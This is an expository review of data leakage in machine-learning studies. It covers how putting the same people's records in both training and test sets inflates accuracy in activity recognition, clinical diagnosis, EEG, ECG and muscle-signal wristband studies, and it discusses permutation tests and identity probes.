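In the February paper, Varga also gave the training curves to three language models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.1) and asked whether the curves showed signs of leakage, meaning that test information had reached the training process. All three called the curves suspicious, although GPT-5.1 added that curves alone can't prove leakage.

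Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, followed this up in April with a larger test. Varga gave six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5) the whole paper as a PDF, but not Varga's critique of it. Each got the same instruction to act as a data scientist and determine whether the procedure was free from data leakage, looking in particular at the evaluation protocol, the confusion matrix and the learning curves. All six concluded that the evaluation was flawed, and named as a main reason that the same people appeared in both the training and test data.

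The answers show that these models can recognise this kind of mistake from an ordinary paper and explain why it matters. That could help reviewers, since the paper passed peer review without describing its split. Varga suggests using the models as auxiliary tools for checking papers, and does not treat their answers as proof.

Varga describes the test as blind, but the instruction named leakage and pointed to the same three pieces of evidence that the February paper had used. The bigger problem is that the test used only one paper, so a model that answered "leakage" to every paper would have passed. Varga would have needed papers with sound evaluations to estimate how often the models raise false alarms, and more flawed papers to estimate how often they miss a flaw. The Wi-Fi papers would be good candidates for the flawed group because the reruns have tested their splits. Agreement among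 six models is also weaker evidence than agreement among six independent experts, since the models probably learned from much of the same literature.

Although the models reached the same verdict, their individual answers contain mistakes. Kimi counted 8,869 samples and GLM-5 about 9,669. DeepSeek incorrectly wrote that Liu and Szirányi had stated they used a random split. GPT-5.2 listed the shared background and lighting as possible sources of leakage, although the gesture network receives only the positions of body points.

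Only one of the models, GLM-5, objected to another fault, which is explicit in the paper. Liu and Szirányi wrote that they kept the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, so they used the test set both to choose the model and to evaluate it. This probably had little effect on the score because the curves had levelled off by then, but a careful reviewer should catch it.

### Where these cases fit among kinds of leakage

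Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed leakage across the sciences in a 2023 article, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. As Varga and Cao summarise it, they drew on 22 earlier reviews and found at least 294 affected papers in 17 fields. (Varga's first re-analysis gives the number as 329.)

The survey sorts leakage into eight types under three headings. The first heading covers failures to separate training from test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using both to select features, and having duplicates in both. The second covers features the model should not have used. The third covers test sets that do not represent the population the researchers want to draw conclusions about, because of temporal leakage (such as training on data from after the test period), dependence between training and test examples, or biased sampling.

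Having the same people in both the training and test sets fits the type of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan label L3.2, dependence between training and test examples. Varga and Cao call the problem "feature leakage", which would put it under the second heading, illegitimate features. That label does not fit well, because a person's way of moving is part of the signal the system will receive in use, so using it is legitimate. Splitting neighbouring video frames between the two sets also belongs to L3.2. The copied participant in OpenWatch is a duplicate, and Liu and Szirányi's use of test accuracy to choose a network is a failure to separate training from test data.

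L3.2 comes under the third heading, so having the same people in the training and test data counts as leakage only when the system has to work for people it wasn't trained on, as a rescue drone does.

These re-analyses do not show how common the fault is in activity recognition. Varga and Cao believe that most Wi-Fi studies put the same people in their training and test data, but say that counting these studies would take an exhaustive series of reruns. Tello and colleagues list 18 papers that split windows at random, but this list doesn't show how common the fault is either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate and why their results support their claims. Answering them would have required Zhang and Jiao, and Liu and Szirányi, to say which people were in their test sets.

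## Diagnosis that recognises the patient instead of the disease

A gesture network that recognises one of its training volunteers must still identify the gesture, but a diagnostic model that recognises one of its training patients can predict the diagnosis from identity alone, because all of a patient's recordings carry the same diagnosis. Identity confounding can therefore produce a near-perfect score from signals that contain no information about the disease.

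Clinical researchers call each measurement a record. A "record-wise" split divides the records at random, which corresponds to a random window split in activity recognition. A "subject-wise" split keeps each person's records together, which corresponds to unseen-subject evaluation.

### Four walkers

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem using four imaginary people and one measurement, walking speed. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4. One person with Parkinson's always walks at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. The patients are slower on average, but the groups overlap.

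Suppose each person supplies ten records and the model predicts the label of each record from all the others. A test record of 0.4 m/s has nine identical records in the training data, all labelled healthy. The same is true for the other three people, so accuracy is 100%. But the model has only memorised the labels of four people (0.2 m/s is sick, 0.4 healthy, 0.6 sick and 1.0 healthy) and has learned nothing about Parkinson's.

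When the researcher holds out one person at a time, the model needs a rule that works for people it was not trained on. A sensible rule is to classify slow walkers as having Parkinson's, with a cut-off of about 0.5. This is right for the fastest and slowest walkers but wrong for the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is 50%. A nearest-neighbours classifier would get all four people wrong, because each person's closest match among the other three belongs to the other group.

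### Error rates on real and simulated people

Saeb and colleagues used activity recognition rather than diagnosis for their test on real data. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the UCI-HAR smartphone recordings and varied the numbers of people and folds. The table gives the error rates.

| People | Folds | Split by person | Split by record |
|---|---|---|---|
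| 2 | 2 | 27% | 2% |
| 30 | 2 | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 | 30 | about 7% | about 2% |

With two people and a split by person, the model learns from one person and is tested on the other, so a high error is expected. The record-wise error is already 2% with two people and does not change significantly with more. However, windows in UCI-HAR overlap by half, so some of the gap between the two errors comes from readings shared by training and test windows. The experiment also can't show the shortcut in the four-walkers example, because every volunteer performed all six activities.

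Saeb and colleagues therefore simulated a diagnostic study. They generated each feature of each record as

value = a·β + b·u + c·v + d·ε

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a deviation fixed for each person, v changes from record to record, and ε is a small amount of background noise. The researchers set a to 0.5 and d to 0.1, and varied b and c between 0 and 2. Each simulated person had 100 records of ten features, and each study had 4 to 32 people, half of them patients. They tested every trained model on ten new simulated people to find its true error.

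The subject-wise error was close to the true error, and the record-wise error was far too low. With few people, making individuals more different (raising b) greatly increased the subject-wise error but hardly affected the record-wise error, because the model had already seen how each person deviated. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, since 32 people are harder to tell apart than four. The simulation defines the true error as the error on new people, so it shows that record-wise evaluation underestimates that error, but not that it is the right error to measure.

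Saeb and colleagues also counted how often researchers used each split. They found 62 papers since 2010 that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and met their criteria. Of these, 28 (45%) split by record and 34 by person. Among the 47 papers that gave a usable figure, the median reported error was 5.6% for splits by record and 13.0% for splits by person. The papers tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The two groups were cited about equally often (medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations). The 45% excludes papers that did not describe their split clearly enough to classify.

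Recent studies still use splits that can put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. *A Pilot Study of VGGish-CNN as a Model*, a Parkinson's study from September 2026, divided 189 voice recordings of 16 people into training, validation and test sets, then cut them into 777 segments. This keeps segments of one recording together but not recordings of one person. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review from the same month, includes two studies that split participants' days at random, one that kept participants apart and one that did not report which it did. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (Rahman, 2026), networks trained to detect early Parkinson's in brain scans of 40 people were almost 100% accurate when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test sets. When people were kept apart, accuracy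 was 60% to 81%, on test sets of only four people.

### The case against splitting by person

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, two peer reviewers of the paper by Saeb and colleagues, with a response from Saeb's team. Little agrees that models can learn the patient's identity instead of the disease, but objects to the remedy.

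Cross-validation gives a trustworthy estimate when the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. Little considers records generated by picking a person at random and then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. Each record depends on which person it came from, but not on any other record. Splitting these records at random meets both conditions, whereas splitting them by person does not, because the training and test sets then come from different people's distributions.

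Little's analysis of voice recordings from a Parkinson's study supports this. For the feature examined, each person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. The average correlation between successive records of the same person was only 0.06. On this evidence, the data lacked the dependence between a person's records that was supposed to justify splitting by person, and the mismatch between people that undermines such a split affected everyone.

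There are three practical objections to splitting data by subject. First, if one patient's disease shows in a way that no other patient's does, leaving that patient out removes the only example, and no model could get the case right. High error under a subject-wise split might then come from missing training data. Second, scores from a few very different people are noisy. Third, keeping people apart does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can learn to recognise age and still do well on held-out people from the same study. Little is concerned that everyone would then trust the result because the researchers had followed the recommended protocol.

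### Which objections hold

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved a result that helps to decide between the two sides. Cross-validation is unbiased if

P(held-out fold, training folds) = P(future case, training data)

where P is the joint distribution of the two things in brackets. In words, the held-out data must be related to the training data in the same way as future cases will be. Correlation between records is not a problem in itself. For new records from the same clusters (here, the same people), random cross-validation is unbiased, and Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common belief that it never suits correlated data. Little is therefore right that clustering alone doesn't rule out a record-wise split. But the same condition rules it out for diagnosis, because the future cases are new people. A patient whose labelled records are in the training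 data has no need of a diagnosis.

In Little's two-step model, a record-wise score correctly estimates the error on another record from the same people. That estimate could be useful for filling in an enrolled patient's symptom score on a day when the patient forgot to report it. To test predictions of how a known patient will fare, Varoquaux recommends holding out later measurements. Saeb and colleagues add that a random split would let the model use a patient's later condition to predict an earlier one.

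The mismatch between distributions is real, but a new patient will also differ from everyone in the training data. If researchers recruit people at random from the population the system will serve, each held-out person is a fair stand-in for the next patient, and the independent draws are people rather than records. Little's low correlation suggests that near-duplicate neighbouring records did not make these recordings recognisable. The remaining explanation is something stable about each person or about the phone and room they used.

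The objection about too little training data is partly valid. In the UCI-HAR experiment, the subject-wise error on 30 people fell from 9% to about 7% when the model trained on 29 people instead of 15. A subject-wise score describes a system trained on a given number of people, and a larger study might do better. The complaint about noise is also fair, and Varoquaux advises test sets of 10% to 20% of the data instead of a single case.

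Little's warning about other confounds fully applies. Reported areas under the curve (AUCs) for voice-based models that screen for Parkinson's and dementia range from 0.85 to 0.97, according to Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient's record higher than a healthy person's, so guessing gives 0.5. Shukla and colleagues point out that an age difference between the groups can produce a high AUC even if the model detects no sign of the disease, and that researchers rarely check for this.

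In *Explicit Mechanistic Causal Analyses or Interventional Trials Are Required*, a commentary on that work, Little (2026) still maintains that splitting by person biases the error estimate and can't correct confounding. Little recommends modelling the causes explicitly and eventually running trials that compare the algorithm with standard care. Matching, one of the usual corrections, works for age because a study can include a patient and a healthy person who are both 60. Little acknowledges that it fails for identity, since the same person doesn't appear in both groups. Until there is a trial, a researcher who wants to remove the advantage of recognising patients has little choice but to keep each patient's data out of either the training set or the test set.

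### Shuffling diagnoses between people

The dispute did not settle how much of a given record-wise score comes from recognising the patient. Saeb and colleagues answered this only for simulated data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that works on any diagnostic dataset with several records per person.

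1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring whose they are.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, moving each person's records as a block. Somebody who receives the label "patient" has it on every record, in training and test alike.
3. Train the model on the training records with the shuffled labels.
4. Score its predictions on the test records against the shuffled labels.
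5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles) and collect the scores.

The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, so a model that could learn only disease would score about 0.5. A model that recognises people can still do well, because each person has the same made-up diagnosis in the training and test sets. The amount by which the shuffled scores exceed 0.5 therefore shows how much a model can achieve from identity alone. If few shuffled scores are as high as the score on the real labels, the model has probably learned something about the disease as well.

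There are six ways to choose which two of the four walkers are patients. A record-wise split gives 100% accuracy for all six, so the 100% on the real diagnoses is no evidence that walking speed indicates Parkinson's.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to three Parkinson's datasets. Two contained voice recordings, one from 32 people and the other from 40. The third, mPower, contained voice recordings and finger-tapping tests that participants did on their phones. The shuffled scores were well above 0.5 in every case. They were highest for mPower's voice data from 22 men (11 patients and 11 healthy men of matching ages, with at least 100 records each).

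In the preprint *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), the model's AUC was 0.952 on the real diagnoses, and the median on shuffled ones was 0.954. About 58% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels. On the tapping data only 1.4% did, so that model had learned something about Parkinson's as well as about the people.

The shuffled scores fell as participants were added, because more people are harder to tell apart. It also became much clearer that the tapping model could detect the disease in unseen people, which supports Little's point about too little training data. The voice model still could not do so after training on 120 people. But a lack of training data cannot explain high scores on made-up diagnoses, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues conclude that it can't be the only reason for the gap between the two splits.

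They also tested Little's two-step model by simulating 20 people whose records were independent draws around a personal average, with no disease effect. A record-wise split gave an AUC of 0.89. Although Little's conditions for cross-validation held, this score was useless as a measure of how well the classifier would diagnose new people.

The test has two limits. First, "identity" here includes everything that stays the same across one participant's records. Participants in mPower recorded themselves, presumably often on the same phone in the same places, so a model may recognise the microphone as easily as the voice. Second, when shuffled labels already give 0.95, a real disease signal can barely raise the score, so a model that fails to beat the shuffles may still have learned something about the disease.

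### Forty children reaching for a bottle

The ceiling matters in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had reported near-perfect accuracy in telling autistic children from others by their movements. Cavallo and colleagues recorded 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, matched for age, sex, height and IQ, as they reached for a bottle of water to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to an adult. Cameras tracked eight markers on each child's hand, and the researchers described each reach by the wrist's speed, acceleration, jerk and height and the opening of the grip, at ten points in the movement. They kept 40 reaches per child.

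The classifier put all 40 children in the right group when the researchers split the reaches at random between training and test sets, but only 30 (75%) when they kept all of each child's reaches in either the training or the test set. They then trained a classifier on the same data to identify the child, and it identified every one of them.

Cavallo and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses in blocks, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues had done. Every shuffled score was above 0.5, and the perfect score on the real diagnoses was not significantly better (p = 0.17). This test can't establish their conclusion that the record-wise classifier had not learned the difference between the groups, because no score can exceed 100%. Accuracy on unseen children was 75%, significantly better than chance (p = 0.01), so the data did contain a difference between the groups, although the record-wise score could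 not show it.

The number of children in the training set had opposite effects on the two scores. The record-wise classifier was already perfect with four children. The subject-wise classifier was at chance with four or ten, but reached 61% with 20 and 75% with 39, which suggests that a larger study would do better.

A record-wise split also led the researchers to a worse classifier. Before training, they chose settings that control, among other things, how closely the classifier fits its training examples. Accuracy on unseen children was 75% when they chose the settings by holding out whole children, but 58%, not significantly better than guessing, when they split reaches at random. The random split favoured settings suited to recognising individual children. Similarly, high random-split scores in the mine experiments went with poor results on a new person.

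Some of the perfect identification may come from the recording session. Each child had one session of about 30 minutes, and marker placement affects measurements such as grip opening. If the researchers attached the markers only once, their exact position would identify the child for the whole session. A second session with the markers refitted would show how much of the signature comes from the child.

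The recordings can also be used to test activity recognition, because every child reached for the bottle with all three intentions. A classifier trained on typically developing children identified the intention in 64% of reaches, and one trained on autistic children in 57%, against 33% for guessing. Both tests split the reaches at random, so every child was in the training data. Shuffling diagnoses between children can't show whether these scores depend on recognising the child, because the label is now the intention, which varies among each child's reaches.

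### Shuffling activity names within each person

Chaibub Neto and colleagues name activity recognition as a case their test does not directly cover. Heartbeat classification is another, since one patient can have both normal and abnormal beats. They suggest restricted permutations, which shuffle labels only within groups of records, but leave the details to future work. No published study appears to have applied their idea to activity data, so the version described here is a reasoned extension, not an established method.

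The researcher should shuffle labels within each person by renaming whole activities, using the same new names in training and test data. For volunteer 12, every walking window might become "sitting" and every sitting window "stairs", while volunteer 13 gets a different set of swaps. This extends the swapped-label example with walking and stairs to any number of activities. Randomly shuffling a person's labels among individual windows would instead leave their walking windows with a mixture of "walking", "sitting" and "stairs". Even a model that knew exactly how this person walks would then score about chance, whether or not it relied on personal signatures.

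After renaming, each person's activities are still as distinct from one another, but a name no longer refers to the same activity for everyone. The researcher trains and tests the model on the same random split as before, repeats this with new sets of names, and compares the scores with chance and with the score on the real names.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose a nearest-neighbours classifier uses only the closest training window, and there are six equally common activities and 1,000 test windows. The table shows where the closest training window comes from in two imaginary datasets.

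| Most similar training window | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same activity | 900 | 300 |
| Another person, same activity | 60 | 660 |
| Another person, different activity | 20 | 20 |
| Same person, different activity | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy with the real names | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy after renaming | about 91% | about 41% |

With the real names, the first two rows are correct, which gives 96% in both datasets. After renaming, matches within the same person stay correct, but a match from another person is correct only when their new names happen to agree, one time in six. In dataset A, the classifier relied almost entirely on each person's own windows, so the shared names made little difference. In dataset B, it relied mostly on what people have in common.

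The result is harder to interpret for a neural network, because renaming forces it to learn each person separately even if it wouldn't have done so with the real names. The radar network of Wang and colleagues recognised activities almost as well on strangers, although the same signals identified people on 70% of clips. A high score after renaming would therefore show only that identity could have produced the original score. Researchers also shouldn't subtract one score from the other to find how much of the original came from identity. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) used restricted permutations to measure the influence of known confounders, but *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) showed that such estimates can be biased.

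Some activities are more common than others, so renaming changes how often each label occurs, and the researcher has to recalculate the chance level. If a person performed only some of the activities, their activity names can be swapped only among those. A random renaming leaves one activity per person unchanged on average, so with few people some activities will still have the same name across people by chance, which is a reason to repeat the test many times.

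With a random window split, neighbouring windows would keep the score on the renamed activities high even if people had no lasting signatures. Two sessions per person would make the test more informative. The researcher would give each person's activities the same new names in both sessions, train on the first and test on the second. A score well above chance would then have to come from something that persists between sessions, such as the person's way of moving or a device they always carry the same way. If the score fell to chance, most of what looked personal under the random split would have been specific to the session.

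## Brain and heart recordings from unseen people

Renaming activities tests a finished score but reveals little about what a trained network has stored about the people in its data. An identity probe examines the network directly, and studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, offer good examples. Some EEG labels are diagnoses, which stay the same for each person, while others, such as emotions and seizures, vary within a person as activities do.

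### Naming 15 people from an emotion model

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, probed a network that recognises four emotions, using SEED-IV, a public collection of EEG recordings of 15 people in three sessions each. Each window of a recording is represented by 310 numbers, one for each pairing of 62 electrodes with five frequency bands. Bindra trained the network on the first two sessions, then trained simple classifiers to identify the person from the network's internal features and tested them on the third session.

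A linear probe, which scores each person by a weighted sum of the features, identified the correct person in 48.1% of windows, against 6.7% for guessing. The third session contributed nothing to training, so neither neighbouring windows nor an electrode position that lasted only one session can explain this. Other kinds of classifier also identified people far more often than chance. The last column shows their accuracy after Bindra removed some of the identity information.

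| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled names | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48% | 7% | 30% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% | 7% | 26% |
| Random forest | 37% | 7% | 34% |
| Small neural network | 43% | 7% | 32% |

The shuffled names are a control. A probe that scored well only because it was flexible, or because some people supplied more windows, would still beat chance with shuffled names, and no probe did. Unlike the permutation test for diagnosis, Bindra's shuffle must have broken the link between a person's training and test windows, because otherwise the probes would have scored as well as they did with the real names.

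The network may only have passed on identity information that was already in the recordings. In *DEFT*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked this for CBraMod, a larger network that other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled EEG. A linear probe identified people more easily from CBraMod's features than from the raw recordings, while task labels were only modestly easier to read from the features. Pretraining had therefore made identity easier to extract, although their test did not hold out whole sessions as Bindra's did.

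### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe does not show that the emotion model uses identity, because the probe is a separate classifier that the researcher trained to predict identity. The emotion model's own output layer may give no weight to the features the probe relies on.

One way to investigate is to remove the identity information and see what happens to the task. If a window's features are a point in space, different people's points cluster around different averages, and those averages differ along certain directions. To remove a direction v (of length 1), the researcher replaces each point z with

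z′ = z − (v · z)v

All windows then have the same position along v, and nothing else about them changes.

Bindra removed 12 directions that distinguished people. The linear probe's accuracy at identifying people fell by 18 points, but the random forest's fell by only 3. Emotion accuracy rose slightly, so the model did not need those 12 directions to recognise emotions in the third session. It may still have used other information about identity, since the probes still identified people four or five times as often as chance. The averages of 15 people can differ along up to 14 directions, so some differences may have survived the removal. The result also comes from three training runs, and all 15 people were in the emotion model's training data, so it can't show whether removing identity helps with strangers.

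In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) tested on new people. They ran recordings of 36 people through three networks pretrained on large EEG collections. Each person rested with their eyes closed and then did mental arithmetic. A linear probe identified the right person in 71% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the network. They then removed from the networks' features every direction along which the people's averages differed, and trained a classifier on some of the people to tell rest from arithmetic. Its balanced accuracy on the other people was 6 to 12 points higher than without the removal. The best network reached 87.5%, just ahead of a simple classifier with hand-designed features, which had beaten all three networks before the removal.

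Personal differences had therefore been interfering with classification. With so few people in the training data, a classifier can mistake some of the differences between them for a difference between rest and arithmetic.

However, the gain may have depended on recordings from the test people. After the removal, the linear probe scored 0.0%, below the 2.8% expected from guessing, which suggests that Lin and colleagues calculated the directions from all the windows, including the test windows. The removal gives everyone the same overall average, so if a person's training windows fall slightly to one side of that average, their test windows must fall on the other. If the arithmetic test used the same features, a real system would need unlabelled recordings from each new user to get the same benefit.

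Removing these directions also removes only the identity information that a linear probe can find. On another dataset, recorded before and after 24 hours without sleep, a small neural network still identified the person in 56% of cases from one model's features. The method can't be used to test diagnosis, because any average difference between patients and healthy people is also a difference between individuals, so removing identity would remove it too.

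### The drop on new patients

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much closed-set evaluation raises EEG scores. They rebuilt two published networks without changing their designs and tested each with both a random split of short segments and a split by person.

The first network had to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. The second had to detect seizures in recordings of 14 people with epilepsy. Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks.

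| Task | Random split | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% |

The Alzheimer's network was no better than guessing on new people, even though the patients were ten years older on average and age alone could have helped it. The seizure network lost less accuracy, probably because each patient has both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal whether a segment contains a seizure, as Brookshire and colleagues explain.

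Some of the seizure network's 14-point loss probably has nothing to do with the person. The 47 seizures lasted about a minute on average, and the researchers cut them into 1.5-second pieces. A random split therefore puts pieces of the same seizure in both the training and test data. Testing on whole held-out seizures from patients in the training data would show how much this matters.

Lin and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy for chronic stress. An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 90.5% on recordings of 17 people, with the same people in the training and test data. That was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 67%. When Lin and colleagues tested the three pretrained networks on people who weren't in the training data, they scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing. Stress can change from day to day, but 14 of the 17 people had the same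 label in all their recordings, so the task was much like a diagnosis.

Brookshire and colleagues also looked at 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to detect a disorder. Only 17 clearly used different people for training and testing throughout. Another 39 were classed as splitting by segment, three used both methods and four were unclear. A few of the 39 may have separated people without saying so, because a paper went into that group if it mentioned cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention separating people. The group also includes studies that trained a separate model for each patient, where testing on the same patient is appropriate.

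Results on new people can vary even more than they do with smartphone sensors. *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026) is a benchmark of EEG recorded under naturalistic conditions. The better of two networks averaged 55.9% LOSO accuracy, but accuracy on individual test folds ranged from 21% to 100%.

### What cross-subject methods recover

Many researchers have tried to close this gap, and *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys their deep-learning methods. It reports that accuracy typically falls from above 95% to about 60% on unseen people, but it cites Brookshire and colleagues for these figures, so they are not a second measurement.

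The survey covers several approaches, including adversarial removal of identity, which had mixed results on motion sensors. Some methods shift each person's data so that different people's averages or patterns of variation match. Others subtract a recording of the person at rest. One group trains a network to produce similar features for different people watching the same video, while another trains it to produce similar features for recordings of the same person. Li, Yan and colleagues suggest that the second approach may make identity easier for a later classifier to ignore, because it separates people clearly.

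Some of these methods need no data from the new user, some need unlabelled recordings and some need labelled ones. In the invented example with walking and stairs, accuracy was about 83% with no data from the new user and about 95% with labelled windows.

Unlabelled windows fall in between. Suppose the newcomer has spent equal time walking and climbing stairs, and the system subtracts their overall average from every window. This removes any offset that the two activities share, which cuts the variance of the offsets from 1 to 0.5 and raises accuracy to Φ(1/√(0.5 + 0.3²)), or about 90%. The system is still mostly wrong for the one person in thirteen whose averages are reversed. If the newcomer has only walked so far, the subtraction also removes the difference between walking and stairs, and the system does no better than guessing.

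The survey gives no overall figure for how much real methods recover. Li, Yan and colleagues say that papers prepare and split their data too differently for their scores to be compared, and that these choices can change a score about as much as a new method does. Comparisons within one paper are more informative, but the researchers warn that the chosen setup may favour the new method.

A recent method from Deng and colleagues divides a pretrained network's features into two parts. It trains one part to be similar across recordings of the same person and gives only the other part to the classifier. They tested it with four pretrained networks on new people from FACED, a dataset with nine emotions. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

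| Pretrained network | Standard training | With features divided |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBrain | 0.516 | 0.530 |
| CBraMod | 0.477 | 0.547 |
| LaBraM | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| CSBrain | 0.344 | 0.520 |

Two of the gains are about 0.01 and one is 0.07. CSBrain gained 0.18, but its standard training was very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs, so the gain may come more from preventing failed runs than from helping the network with unseen people. FACED has no matching score on familiar people here, so these gains can't be expressed as a share of the gap between familiar and unseen people.

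### Heartbeats that look normal in a stranger

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and software can label each beat. As with seizures, recognising the patient doesn't reveal the label. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one existing type of image-style network on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia dataset, which has 48 recordings and about 109,000 beats. They compared a random split of the beats with a split by patient.

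The network did especially badly on two kinds of abnormal beat. Supraventricular beats start above the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and usually come early. Fusion beats blend a normal beat with one that starts in the ventricles. The table gives recall, the share of such beats that the network found.

| Beat type | Share of all beats | Recall, random split | Recall, unseen patients |
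|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular | 2.5% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion | 0.7% | 87.5% | 0.5% |

The dataset has only 803 fusion beats, yet the network learned to detect most of them under the random split, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. In that split, the training data included other beats from the same patient, some only seconds away, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the patient from that of the recording session.

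Accuracy falls most on rare beats, partly because they are hard to recognise without knowing the patient's normal beat. A supraventricular beat has nearly the same main spike as the patient's normal beats, and differs mostly in its timing and in a small wave before the spike. A fusion beat is partly a normal beat. Examples of these beats from the training patients may therefore not help much with a new patient.

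When the evidence is weak, a classifier trained to make few errors picks the most common label. The dataset has 33 normal beats for every supraventricular beat and 113 for every fusion beat. To minimise errors between normal and supraventricular, the classifier should pick supraventricular only if the signal is more than 33 times as likely under that label as under normal. Training on similar beats from the same patient can provide evidence that strong. For a patient not in the training data, the classifier has less information about what a normal beat looks like, so fewer abnormal beats pass the threshold.

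Giving rare classes more weight in training lowers that threshold, but when Li, Fang and colleagues tried it on another network, macro-F1 on unseen patients rose only from 0.468 to 0.480. Their own system benefited much more from extra training segments that placed rare beats at different positions. Its macro-F1 was 0.593 with these segments and 0.426 without them. More varied examples can therefore help, even when they come from the same patients.

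Overall accuracy barely reflects these failures. The test set of unseen patients has about 50,000 beats, of which 1,833 are supraventricular and 388 are fusion beats. If recall on these two types fell as in the table and nothing else changed, accuracy would drop by less than 4 points. The network's accuracy on these patients was 83.9%, lower than the roughly 88% it would have scored by calling every beat normal. Its macro-F1 was 0.423, against about 0.23 for always answering "normal", so the network had learned something about abnormal beats, but not enough to be of much use.

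Li, Fang and colleagues built a system that reads ten seconds of signal at a time, so it can compare each beat with its neighbours from the same patient without labels. On unseen patients, it reached 95.1% accuracy and found 32% of supraventricular beats, three times the share the older network found. The added context may not account for all of the improvement, because the two systems differ in many other ways. The new system still labelled 64% of supraventricular beats and 91% of fusion beats as normal. One of its intended uses is reviewing completed long recordings, where a clinician could first label some of the patient's own beats to calibrate it. Testing on beats from much later in the recording would show how much this calibration helps.

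## Muscle-signal wristbands trained on thousands of people

Most of the datasets described so far contain fewer than 100 people, so they can't show whether training on many more would make a model accurate on people it wasn't trained on. Meta tested this with a wristband that reads muscle activity and lets people control a computer with small hand movements. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes three models for the wristband: one that estimates how fast the wrist is bending, one that detects nine finger and thumb gestures, and one that transcribes handwriting done without a pen.

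### The same gesture on another wrist

When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, all the muscle fibres it controls contract and produce an electrical pulse. Surface electromyography (sEMG) measures these pulses through the skin, and each electrode records the sum of the pulses that reach it. Meta's band has 16 channels around the wrist, 10.6 to 15 millimetres apart depending on its size. Rotating the band by about a centimetre therefore moves each muscle's signal to the neighbouring channel.

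In *emg2qwerty*, a typing dataset recorded with the same device, Sivakumar, Seely and colleagues (2024) attribute variation to the position of the band, to differences in people's anatomy and physiology, and to differences in how people perform the same action, such as which finger they use for a key or how hard they press. Signal strength alone can differ tenfold between people or sessions (Hadidi, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *SplashNet*).

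Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people on two to four sessions, then tested it on another session. Participants took the band off and repositioned it between sessions. Each model improved substantially with more training sessions when tested on the person it was trained on. It did much worse on anyone else, and extra sessions barely helped. For 98% of people, their own model performed better than all 99 others. The researchers also found no clusters of similar people, so training a separate model for each of a few types of user would not have solved the problem.

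### How error falls as people are added

They then trained general models on up to 130 people for the wrist, up to 4,800 for gestures and up to 6,527 for handwriting. They tested these models on fixed groups of other people, with 22 for the wrist, 100 for gestures and 50 for handwriting.

For handwriting, the measure is the character error rate, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the text. Its fitted curve for the largest model is

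error (%) = 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36)

where N is the number of training people in hundreds. The table gives values calculated from this curve and from the one for gestures.

| People in training | Handwriting error | Gesture error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 16% |
| 400 | 18% | 12% |
| 1,600 | 12% | 9% |
| 4,800 | 9% | 8% |
| 6,527 | 8% | not tested |

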